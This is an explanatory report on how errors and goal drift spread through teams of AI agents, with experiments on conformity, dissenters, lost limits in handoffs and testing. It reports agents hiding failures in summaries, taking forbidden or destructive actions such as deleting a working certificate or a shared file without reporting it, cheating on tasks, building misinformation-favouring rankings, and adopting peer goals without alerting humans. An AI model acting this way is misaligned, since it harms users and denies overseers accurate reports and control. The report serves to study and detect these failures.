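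The researchers also told the models which group each participant belonged to: AI or human, one model family or another, or simply Blue or Green. The table shows how often models gave up their correct answer for the majority's wrong one. With no group labels and no ally, they did so 13.3% of the time when they answered immediately and 6.7% when they reasoned first.

| Wrong majority | How the model answered | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
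|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | Immediately | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The model's own group | After reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| The other group | Immediately | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| The other group | After reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When the model and the majority belonged to the same group, an ally from that group made almost no difference, while an ally from the other group made the model more likely to follow the wrong majority. This is a problem for mixed-model teams, because the agent most likely to notice a shared error may be the one the others treat as an outsider.

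Reasoning removed most of these effects in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but in the hiring-panel experiment by Mansuri and colleagues, reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more often. The results probably differ because of what the agents knew. Soffer and colleagues' models had everything they needed to work out the answer, while the evidence visible to the hiring panel favored the wrong candidate. Reasoning protects an agent from the majority's errors when it has enough information to check the answer, but not when it lacks a necessary fact.

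The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the other participants gave only a letter as their answer, whereas a dissenter in a real team can give reasons. Still, a lone dissenter also struggled when *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o. An agent saw four other agents' answers to questions that the team had disagreed about. When none of the four answers was correct, the agent was right 5.6% of the time. This rose to 14.0% with one correct answer and 61.2% with two. A team that relies on one agent to correct the rest is taking a large risk, even if that agent is right.

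### What assigned dissenters have achieved

The largest reported gain comes from medicine. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added a dissenter called the Catfish Agent to a team of agents playing medical specialists. It looks for missed diagnoses and weak reasoning, and challenges the group more forcefully when the others agree quickly. In one case, the agents wanted to give a patient with kidney disease a drug that protects the kidneys and heart. The Catfish Agent, playing a kidney specialist, pointed out that this didn't deal with her high blood pressure, and asked how they would lower it without raising her potassium. The paper reports that challenges like this led the team to the correct option.

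On a set of hard exam questions, the dissenter raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o team from 36% to 50%. On questions of medium difficulty, the agents agreed without any discussion 17.1% of the time, down from 61.8%. The gain in accuracy depended on the dissenter's placement and tone. The team scored 39% when only the moderator used the dissenter, 44% when only the specialists did, and 45% when both did and the tone was neutral. It scored 50% when both used the dissenter and the tone depended on how strongly the others agreed.

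The comparison with a team that had no dissenter makes these gains look better than they are. On the same questions, GPT-4o scored 48% with a method that automatically searches for a good sequence of prompts, and 45% with one in which a single model plays several characters. With only about 100 questions, the difference between 48% and 50% could easily be chance. The dissenter may have repaired a badly organized team without making it better than simpler alternatives. Wang and colleagues' main results don't include how often the dissenter talked the team out of a correct diagnosis.

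Changing the agents' personalities achieved less. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for eight personalities, ranging from a "troublemaker" that values independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" that values harmony, and tried every combination in two-agent debates. On common-sense questions, the best of 45 combinations raised the score of two Qwen agents from 83.6% to 83.9%. For a Qwen and a Llama agent, the best of 81 combinations raised it from 81.0% to 82.1%. Picking the best of so many combinations would produce gains this size by luck. The worst results generally came from highly agreeable agents, so the clearest lesson is to avoid instructions that ask agents to get along.

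Adding a judge helped more. When a separate Qwen agent read the mixed pair's debate and chose the answer, the score rose from 81.0% to 86.5%, and the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

Assigning roles can also make agents' errors more varied, even when the agents don't argue with each other. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as a skeptic and a subject expert. The effective number of agents rose from 1.57 to 2.05, almost as high as with different models. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

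Discussion takes extra computing even when no agent is assigned a role. Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 questions and then reconsider the ones they disagreed on. The majority was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents saw one another's reasoning or thought again alone, but sharing the reasoning used 57% more tokens. A single agent scored 75.13% with a tenth of the tokens. A firm that wants to test a dissenter should compare it with agents that get the same amount of computing time to check their own work. Otherwise, the firm can't tell whether the dissent helped.

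### The cost of false alarms

A mistaken objection wastes time if the team rejects it and does more harm if the team accepts it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when somebody falsely blames their correct work for a problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent found no replacement and recognized that removing the certificate would stop secure connections. It removed the certificate anyway and caused an outage.

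Mao and colleagues ran 14 recent models on 365 such tasks. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work after finding the evidence that supported it. The tasks were harder than many real disputes because the agent couldn't reach the systems containing the facts that would have settled them. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts. Software that monitored for warning signs and held back risky changes cut the measured damage by 74%.

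These results suggest that an objection should lead to a check before it leads to a change. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula that helps show when a critic is worth having. Let q be the share of objections that are mistaken. The team gives in to a mistaken objection with probability f, which costs b in damaged work. It accepts a valid objection with probability s, and leaving a real error in place costs m. The expected cost per objection is then

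q × b × f + (1 − q) × m × (1 − s)

If the team ignored every objection, the cost would be (1 − q) × m. Leaving aside the cost of running the critic, it is therefore worth having if

q × b × f < (1 − q) × m × s

Suppose that 80% of the objections are mistaken, the team gives in to 30% of those, and it accepts 75% of the valid ones. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.15, so the critic does more harm than good. If the team must check the records before changing anything and then gives in to only 5% of mistaken objections, the left side falls to 0.04 and the critic is worth having.

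The critic is also worth having without such checks if missing an error does ten times as much harm as damaging correct work. For the dishwasher maker, a missed error could cost more than €1 million a year, while a mistaken objection to the market figure would take someone a few minutes to check in a table. A critic of the market study would therefore be worth having even if it were usually wrong. For an agent that can delete a working security certificate, damaging correct work may do more harm than missing an error.

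*Thinking-in-Bets* also warns that an agent that assesses its work only after reading an objection may reinterpret its earlier checks or start to agree. The team should record how confident it is, and why, before it sees the objection.

### Setting up the team

Whatever models a firm uses, the agents should answer separately before any discussion. Soffer and colleagues recommend this because an agent that copies the majority adds a vote without adding evidence. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a different problem, that of identifying which part of a team had caused a failure. Each agent reviewed the events independently, then voted privately. This beat a single AI evaluator in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of failures. When the agents read one another's reviews before voting, they tended to blame the same part,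 often the wrong one. Letting them question one another took more computation and didn't fix the problem.

This advice applies when each agent has enough information to form an opinion. If the facts are spread across the team, as in the hiring panel, private votes alone would repeat the first impression. The agents should then record their answers, share the evidence, and vote again.

During the discussion, the agents don't need to know which developer's model wrote an answer, whether a person wrote it, or how senior its author is. Soffer and colleagues found that when they called the majority "safety-aligned", models gave up a correct answer for the majority's wrong one in 19.6% of trials instead of 13.3%, although nothing backed up the label. But if the agents can't tell sources apart, they can't learn that one is unreliable. Giving each source a fixed number would solve this. The manager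 should keep the real names. A person's objection should stop the work until somebody resolves it, because the agents may dismiss it as an outsider's if it counts as only one vote among theirs.

Using different models helps little if they all see the same evidence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), three models from different developers all answered a set of medical and security questions correctly. The researchers then showed all three the same true but misleading sentence with each question and let them discuss it. Of 232 teams whose first vote was wrong, 11 recovered, while 55 of 232 teams whose first vote was right switched to a wrong answer. The researchers chose sentences that had already misled one of the models, so these failure rates are far higher than a firm should expect.

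The Colombian test supports the same conclusion. Two of its ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that none of the models had received, and at most one model got either of them right. Giving one model the resolution would probably have helped more than adding a sixteenth model.

For the market study, the dishwasher maker could have one agent read the trade association's table while another, running on a different model, estimates the market from the published accounts of repair firms. The second agent should not see the €84 million figure until it has finished. If its estimate is around €20 million, somebody will have to explain the gap. This takes more work than a second reading of the table, so it makes sense mainly for the few figures that a decision depends on.

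If the firm also wants a dissenter, that agent should have to name the record that contradicts a claim, as an AI reviewer of research should. The firm should reward the dissenter for being right rather than for objecting. If a correct objection earns four points and a mistaken one loses one, an agent maximizing its score should object whenever it is more than 20% sure, because at 20% the expected gain (0.2 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1). If false alarms do a lot of harm, the firm can instead award one point for a correct objection and deduct four for a mistaken one, and the agent should then object only when it is more than 80% sure.

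Putting this rule in a prompt may not change how agents behave in a discussion. Yao and colleagues cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) as evidence that models often abandon correct answers to agree with their peers. The firm can instead use the scores to choose a dissenter, by running several versions and keeping the one whose objections hold up best when somebody checks them. Only objections that would change a decision should count, or the firm may end up keeping the version that is best at finding trivial errors, such as spelling mistakes.

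## Whether shared errors can hide drift from human goals

The dishwasher maker's agents were wrong about a fact, but agents can also share a false belief about what the people in charge want. Goal drift occurs when what agents pursue gradually departs from what those people want. If all the agents work toward the same altered goal, their reports will agree and may even be accurate, so a manager could easily miss the change.

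### How drift could stay hidden

Suppose the dishwasher maker asks its agents to raise income from repair contracts at home, but not to sell them to restaurants whose machines are still under warranty. The argument that drift could stay hidden goes like this:

1. The goal passes through summaries and subtasks. The lead asks a sales agent to increase the number of contracts.
2. A limit gets lost on the way. The sales agent's instructions don't mention warranties.
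3. Each agent takes the goal it inherits as given. The sales agent writes to every customer, a pricing agent offers a discount for signing quickly, and a reviewer checks that the numbers add up.
4. The reports describe progress toward the altered goal: "300 new contracts, confirmed by sales, pricing and review."
5. The manager sees that the agents agree and assumes that the project is going well.

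The figure of 300 is correct, but 120 of the contracts cover repairs that the restaurants would have got for free. All three agents learned the goal from the lead, so their agreement is no evidence that the lead passed it on correctly.

The first step needs little proof because agent organizations routinely divide and summarize work. Experiments support the second and third steps, though often with handoffs that researchers designed to go wrong. Individual cases support the fourth. The last step is mostly conjecture, because none of the experiments described below follows an altered goal to a human manager and measures how often the manager notices the change.

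### Lost limits, proxies and concealment

The 120 unwanted contracts could have come about in several ways. In the story above, the sales agent was missing a limit because it never received the warranty rule. Another agent might have the rule but pursue a proxy for the goal, treating the number of contracts as what really matters because that is what it was instructed to count. A third might know that the manager would object and deliberately conceal the warranty sales, leaving them out of its report to avoid being stopped.

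Only concealment requires an intention to mislead. An agent that never received the warranty rule can't hide that it is breaking the rule, and an agent that mistakes the count for the goal reports the count because it seems most relevant. Either would probably answer truthfully if the manager asked how many of the new customers had a warranty. Metric gaming can be a mixed case if an agent notices that the score no longer matches the goal and doesn't mention it.

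*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that some summaries models wrote for themselves during training contained instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later training. An agent that continues from such a summary might hide a failure because it is following its notes, without having decided to deceive anyone.

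### How limits get lost

A limit can stay in the record even after agents stop treating it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent notes that a document can't leave the company because the security team hasn't approved it. The handoff note to the next agent mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

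In all 1,296 such cases that Sun and colleagues studied, the reviewer had recognized the limit. When the handoff left the problem to someone else, 76.7% of the notes no longer treated the limit as binding, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. After several rounds of summarizing, 97.2% of the notes no longer treated it as binding, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In a further test, the researchers put the full limit back into damaged notes, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

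These rates are much higher than a firm should expect, because the researchers designed the handoffs to weaken the limits and the acting agents' instructions allowed them to proceed if a note contained only a caveat. The more worrying result for a manager is that an instruction to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes were still faulty. Anyone who checked only the agents' actions would have concluded that the handoffs were working.

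*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a missing limit is enough to cause violations or whether agents also need pressure or temptation. Five models did ordinary jobs such as sorting email, where the forbidden action was deleting messages. Neither pressure to finish nor the chance to break the limit caused many violations by itself. When a summary had left out the limit and the forbidden action was available, agents took that action in 55% of runs, and in 62% of runs in ten other kinds of work. Restoring the limit in those ten reduced the rate to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available.

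Here too, the researchers removed the limits on purpose. When they condensed the history but kept the limits, there were no violations. A firm could therefore let its agents summarize, and have software copy the limits word for word into every new context window.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured information losses between agents that were not deliberately introduced. In 29 of 292 software builds, or 9.9%, the lead agent had a detail that the work required but never passed it to the coding agent. All 29 were among the 126 builds that involved attachments, and most were in compliance review. The missing details were things like data field names rather than ethical limits, but a lead agent could omit a warranty rule in the same way.

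Chu studied the opposite problem, in which agents add rules that don't exist. In tests with two small open-weight models, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, while 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. In one case of false permission, a person had approved a change and withdrawn the approval two steps later, but the summary included only the approval. The agent that continued from this summary made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral text, the agent never made the change.

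Reassuringly, the invented rules made agents too cautious more often than too bold. But an agent that condenses its memory every 25 minutes writes about 19 summaries in an eight-hour day. If each summary had an independent 1.3% chance of containing a false permission, the agent would have a 22% chance of writing at least one that day. Ordinary work would probably give it fewer opportunities to make this error, because Chu built the tasks around permissions.

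Clear wording also helps. Chu's agents started with the vague instruction "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on one set of tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on another. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

Some of what gets lost may be hard to write down. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that neither a stronger model nor instructions to the agent writing the handoff solved the problem. If a rule becomes apparent only after several attempts at a task, an agent that stops too early can't pass it on, and its successor lacks the experience to work it out. A manager's unstated reasons for a goal could be lost in the same way.

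### Organizations that did better business and behaved worse

The most direct evidence that a group can depart from standards its members usually follow comes from Anthropic. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and agent organizations 12 tasks, each with an unethical solution that could bring better business results.

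Ten of the tasks were consulting projects modeled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits and noted that its most profitable borrowers included poorer households and some minority communities, who often paid late fees or extended their loans. In the organizations, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent also received a list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them.

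The other two tasks were software projects. One system recommended news articles, some of them false, and the other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent divided the work, and the coding agents had to approve one another's changes.

Language models scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 on business value, and separately on how well the proposals followed principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how the model should behave. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, such as the share of false articles recommended.

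With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. They refused more often, and a refusal earned the top ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals.

In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 on ethics and 2 on business value. An organization of agents proposed focusing on zip codes where households earned less than $45,000 and offering loans designed to encourage refinancing. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the only result was a plan for documents defending the strategy to regulators. The organization scored 2.5 on ethics and 5.5 on business value.

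Agents that refused to take part didn't stop the others. The others left them out of further emails and passed contributions among themselves, so the agent writing the final proposal heard mainly from agents that had taken part. This could happen without any agent deciding to suppress an objection, because each only had to write to the colleagues who were helping with its task.

To check the automated scores, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents averaged 0.72 and the organizations 0.38. The automated scores for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists, but the gap between single agents and organizations was far too large to be due to chance.

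The news task shows how a group can stop pursuing a goal that is still in its documents. The instructions limited misinformation to 5% of the 50 recommended articles. In one run, an agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Neither agent saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent, which also exceeded the limit. The faulty formula would make sense for a list of suspicious articles that a moderator should check first, so the coding agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for.

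Shen and colleagues say that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap, though they give no separate figures for these fixes. The software teams already required approval from a colleague, but the transcripts show that this achieved little because reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the change. In one run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximized misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

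The table shows how much lower organizations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap varied greatly between models.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor by the same amount alone and in organizations, so the gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its organizations less effective. For Opus 4.1, changing the organization's structure made little difference across 90 versions.

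The consulting results are weaker evidence of drift than they may appear, because the bank had practically asked for the strategy it received. The organization departed more from Anthropic's principles than from its client's wishes. The news task is closer to the dishwasher example, because the instructions stated the limit. All of these projects were short, so they show what can get lost when agents divide up work, but not whether a group's goal keeps changing over weeks. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that a study of today's models might find smaller gaps, though not necessarily on every task.

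### Drift over long runs

Arike and colleagues (2025) measured how well single agents kept to a goal over more than 100,000 tokens. Every model they tested drifted somewhat when it faced competing goals, seemingly in part because agents increasingly continued patterns in their own history as it grew longer.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated fund and had to maximize profit, while messages urged it to buy shares in companies with low emissions instead. The researchers measured drift by how the agent spent its budget. If it invested the whole budget, its score was the fraction in the wrong stocks, so an agent that put $300,000 of $1 million into those stocks scored 0.3.

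Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. The researchers then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they worked alone, moved further from it. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but often failed to return the fund to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

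In a longer version of the test, the agents first had to reduce emissions and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini again went first, and only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the fund within ten steps of taking over. The others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. A manager who checked only recent purchases would have thought these agents were following the profit goal.

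An agent's own history can have the same effect. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, the researchers changed the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit when run without reasoning, but Claude usually switched to the new goal when it could reason first.

These results matter for agent organizations because their members constantly take over one another's work, and a firm may use a cheap model for the simpler parts. A strong agent that would never have drifted alone could inherit a weaker agent's goal. But the size of the effect in real work is unknown, because all the takeovers in the first test continued the same run by GPT-4o-mini, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a similar experiment with hospital patients gave different results.

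Agents may also pick up goals from their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July incident in which agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective" and adopted goals from one another, though some refused to join in. Gizmodo, drawing on an investigation by METR, reports that agents justified their behavior by what their peers were doing and that none of them alerted a human.

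### The case that someone would notice

There is a good argument that drift on this scale would not stay hidden for long, because it changes what agents do, and their actions leave traces. In the dishwasher example, restaurants would complain when they discovered they had paid for repairs that were already free, and a clerk could find all 120 bad contracts by comparing the sales list with the warranty records. Menon and colleagues could calculate drift from the fund's holdings without asking the agents anything. In the news task, counting the false articles among 50 recommendations was enough to reveal the drift.

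Agents also tend to state what they are doing. One of the agents in OpenAI's July incident wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original task. OpenAI's software for monitoring such reasoning had not been running on those tests. OpenAI later found that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents affected another company.

Models also don't seem to dismiss people as outsiders. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models adopted a human majority's wrong answer 11.8% of the time, which is not clearly less than the 13.3% rate without group labels. This suggests that a person's correction would usually influence models, although Village agents have rejected one that contradicted their shared history.

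Human organizations drift too. Shen and colleagues based each of their consulting tasks on something that real companies or campaigns had been accused of doing. One was Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which cost the company up to $14.7 billion. Firms already use audits, separation of duties and complaint lines to catch such behavior, and most of these can work for agents as well. A manager can also read everything an agent has written, which is rarely possible with an employee.

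This argument is convincing that people could discover drift, but less convincing that they would discover it in time. A reviewer can spot the problem in the traces only by comparing them with the original goal, and one who has inherited the altered goal will compare them with that instead. How long discovery takes also depends on the work. Restaurants would complain within months, but a misleading safety assessment might go unnoticed until a developer had released a dangerous system.

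The comparison with human organizations also has a limit. An employee who hears about the warranty rule at a meeting will probably remember it a week later and may object when a colleague ignores it. An agent may lose the rule the next time it condenses its memory, and so may every agent that relies on its notes.

### Telling drift from ordinary error

Suppose the manager finds that some restaurants under warranty have bought contracts. The cause could be an ordinary error rather than drift, for instance if the sales agent knows the rule but misreads some dates. The most useful test is to restore the original goal, including its limits, and see what the agents do when following it would lower the number they report. The manager could write the warranty rule into every agent's instructions, then give the agents a new list of customers, half of them under warranty.

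| Cause | Likely behavior after the manager restores the rule | What the agents' notes would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | A few wrong sales continue until someone corrects the dates | The rule and some wrong dates |
| Lost limit | The wrong sales stop | No mention of the rule before the manager restored it |
| Pursuit of a proxy | The agents look for other ways to raise the count | The count as the main aim |
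| Concealment | The wrong sales stop only where the manager can see them | Warranty sales that the reports leave out |

The experiments by Sun, Ying and their colleagues support the prediction for a lost limit, since restoring the limit ended the violations almost immediately. The other rows are reasonable guesses, though the prediction for a proxy fits Arcadia Impact's third run, in which agents went back to chasing a score after three attempts to redirect them. Notes are the least reliable sign, because an agent concealing something may also leave it out of its notes.

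The manager should also check whether the mistakes add or lose contracts. An agent that misreads dates will sell to some restaurants it should leave alone and pass over others it could have sold to. If the two mistakes were equally likely, twelve independent mistakes would all add contracts only once in 4,096 cases, so that result would be a strong sign that the agents were pursuing the count. But a shared error can also make all twelve add contracts, for example if one agent recorded every warranty as a year too short and the others copied the dates. The manager should therefore trace each mistake to its source before counting it, and treat all twelve as one if they come from the same wrong entry.

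## Measuring an agent organization before giving it real work

The dishwasher maker can find out how its agents treat a warranty rule without waiting for 120 bad contracts. It can give them tasks with known answers in a copy of its systems where mistakes can't reach a customer. These tests can show how often the agents agree on something false, how long they keep relying on it, and how often it ends up in a report that a manager would act on.

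### Testing more than the models

Public scores help a firm choose models, but they measure how well a model does a job, not how a group of agents handles a mistake. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

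The best agent passed this test on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This is rapid progress, but the score leaves out much of what an office does, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people and those whose results take time to appear.

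The score also doesn't measure whether an agent knows that it has failed. Out of 1,000 such projects, Fable 5.2 would complete about 413 well and 587 badly. If it admitted 95% of its failures, about 7% of the projects it reported as successful would be bad. If it admitted only half, its score would be the same, but that figure would rise to about 42%.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

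A low average can hide a serious problem. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. It might have cheated occasionally in all of them, or always in two and never in the other 23. In the second case, a firm whose work resembles those two scenarios could see cheating in almost every run.

Even a low rate of cheating matters when agents do many tasks. If an organization does 50 tasks a week and each independently has a 0.8% chance of involving cheating, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. At 8.0%, it is almost certain. The harm then depends on whether a reviewer notices the cheating or other agents build on the result. A ranking of models doesn't measure either of these.

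The dishwasher maker should therefore test all five agents together, with the instructions, shared document, memory settings and reviewer they will use at work. The test should end with the status report to the manager. The firm can have people compare the finished work as a whole with a good human example, as Mazeika and colleagues did for the Remote Labor Index. They found that checklists were often insufficient because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

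### One agent with the same budget

If one agent could do the job equally well for the same money, the firm would have no reason to risk errors spreading through a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) makes this comparison in 260 configurations, using nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements of agents. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were teams whose agents worked independently, debated, reported to a central coordinator, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with one another. The table shows average success rates.

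| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The relative change ranged from a gain of 80.8% for coordinated teams in finance to a loss of 70% for independent agents in Minecraft. Agents in finance could study company filings, news and operations at the same time, but each step in Minecraft depended on the last. A single Minecraft agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team created unnecessary tasks such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

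Kim, Gu and colleagues also report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating ones, 5.1 for the mixed arrangement and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. They analyzed the tokens in records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, so a factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. They used one number per arrangement for all six sets of tasks.

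Counting failed tasks gives a ratio much smaller than 17.2. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and independent teams failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often. For the other three arrangements, the average success rates imply ratios between 0.98 and 1.03. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

The large factor is also hard to interpret as error reinforcement, because the independent agents never exchanged messages. A program joined their answers. The agents could make the same mistake, but they couldn't adopt it from one another. In a separate classification of errors, the researchers recorded no coordination failures for them.

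When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to predict success from several properties of the teams, the amplification factor was not a significant predictor (p = 0.658). If it had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about two times in three. The factor has only five values, and the same value applies to both the gains in finance and the losses in Minecraft. Differences in efficiency and extra communication explained the results better.

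Higher amplification did go with worse performance where single agents were already good (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 19 effects. With that many tests, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if none of the effects were real.

Their best-known practical rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, also calls for caution. The result that held after both of their statistical corrections shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams. The estimate of the loss from adding agents was less certain. The rule did match 15 of 16 combinations of models and tasks in the two software benchmarks, so it is a reasonable guess to test, but the dishwasher maker shouldn't rely on it to choose its team.

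The comparison also depends on what "the same budget" covers. Each configuration had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which is very little for a job that lasts hours, and a team had to divide them among its agents. But teams that communicated also took about four to six times as many turns as a single agent. The firm should compare total costs, including rereading documents and messages.

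The test also needs enough jobs. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks per configuration, so a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Giving the same jobs to both the team and the single agent helps, because the firm can ignore those on which both succeed or both fail. Suppose that leaves 20 jobs, and the single agent succeeds on 15 of them and the team on the other 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time. For a split of 14 to 6, the figure is about 12%, so a firm that got that result should run more jobs before deciding.

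### Planting false facts

A team may win that comparison and still repeat a false figure for days. To measure this, the dishwasher maker can put a known error into each of 50 test projects, such as a five-year total labeled "annual". Some errors should go in the lead's instructions, some in a worker's notes and some in the shared document, because where an error starts affects how far it spreads.

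The firm then has to decide what counts as adopting an error. An agent that relies on the error has adopted it, so the pricing analyst's estimate of €4.2 million would count even if the analyst never repeated the €84 million figure. *From Spark to Fire* does not count an agent as adopting a claim if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

When that study tested different team layouts, an average of 82% to 100% of agents held the planted claim at the end, depending on the layout. The claim was a meaningless codeword, so these shares aren't a forecast, but a firm can use the same measure to compare two versions of its own team.

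Hypothetical results from the 50 projects might look like this:

| What happened to the planted error | Projects |
|---|---|
| At least one other agent adopted it | 30 |
| Most of the agents adopted it | 18 |
| It reached the manager's status report | 12 |
| It reached the report without any warning | 9 |
| Agents still used it two days after a correction | 6 |

The 9 unmarked errors matter most to the manager, and the 6 lasting ones show that corrections don't always work. If 18 projects reached a false consensus but only one error got into a report, the agents would be wasting time, but the final review would be keeping most false conclusions out of the reports.

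It is hard to measure how long errors last because some will still be in use when the test ends. Suppose that agents adopt 30 errors, drop 24 of them after an average of one day, and still hold the other six when the test ends on day five. Reporting an average lifetime of one day would leave out those six, which the firm should worry about most. A better measure is the share of errors still in use after each day.

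The firm should also plant some surprising facts that are true, such as a sudden fall in orders, to check that the agents don't reject every unusual claim. Natural mistakes can be harder or easier to catch than planted ones, so the manager should also count the errors the agents introduce themselves.

### Using finished projects

Planted errors test how agents handle facts, but much of the firm's work ends in a judgment. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests on finished projects. These projects should have ended after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data stops, so that it can't remember the answer. They also suggest having non-experts solve such problems with agents' help, while researchers vary the team's structure and how people review its work.

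A firm has an advantage here because most of its projects were never public. The dishwasher maker could give its agents the files it had in March 2025, when it was considering a new spare-parts warehouse, and ask for a recommendation. The company now knows what the warehouse cost and how much customers ordered. It could run 40 such projects with a reviewer that sees only the shared document, then repeat them with a reviewer that opens the original sources.

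Graders should judge the agents on what the files supported at the time as well as on what happened later, because a sensible plan can fail when a port closes and a careless one can succeed by luck. They should write down the important facts and reasonable conclusions before reading the agents' answers.

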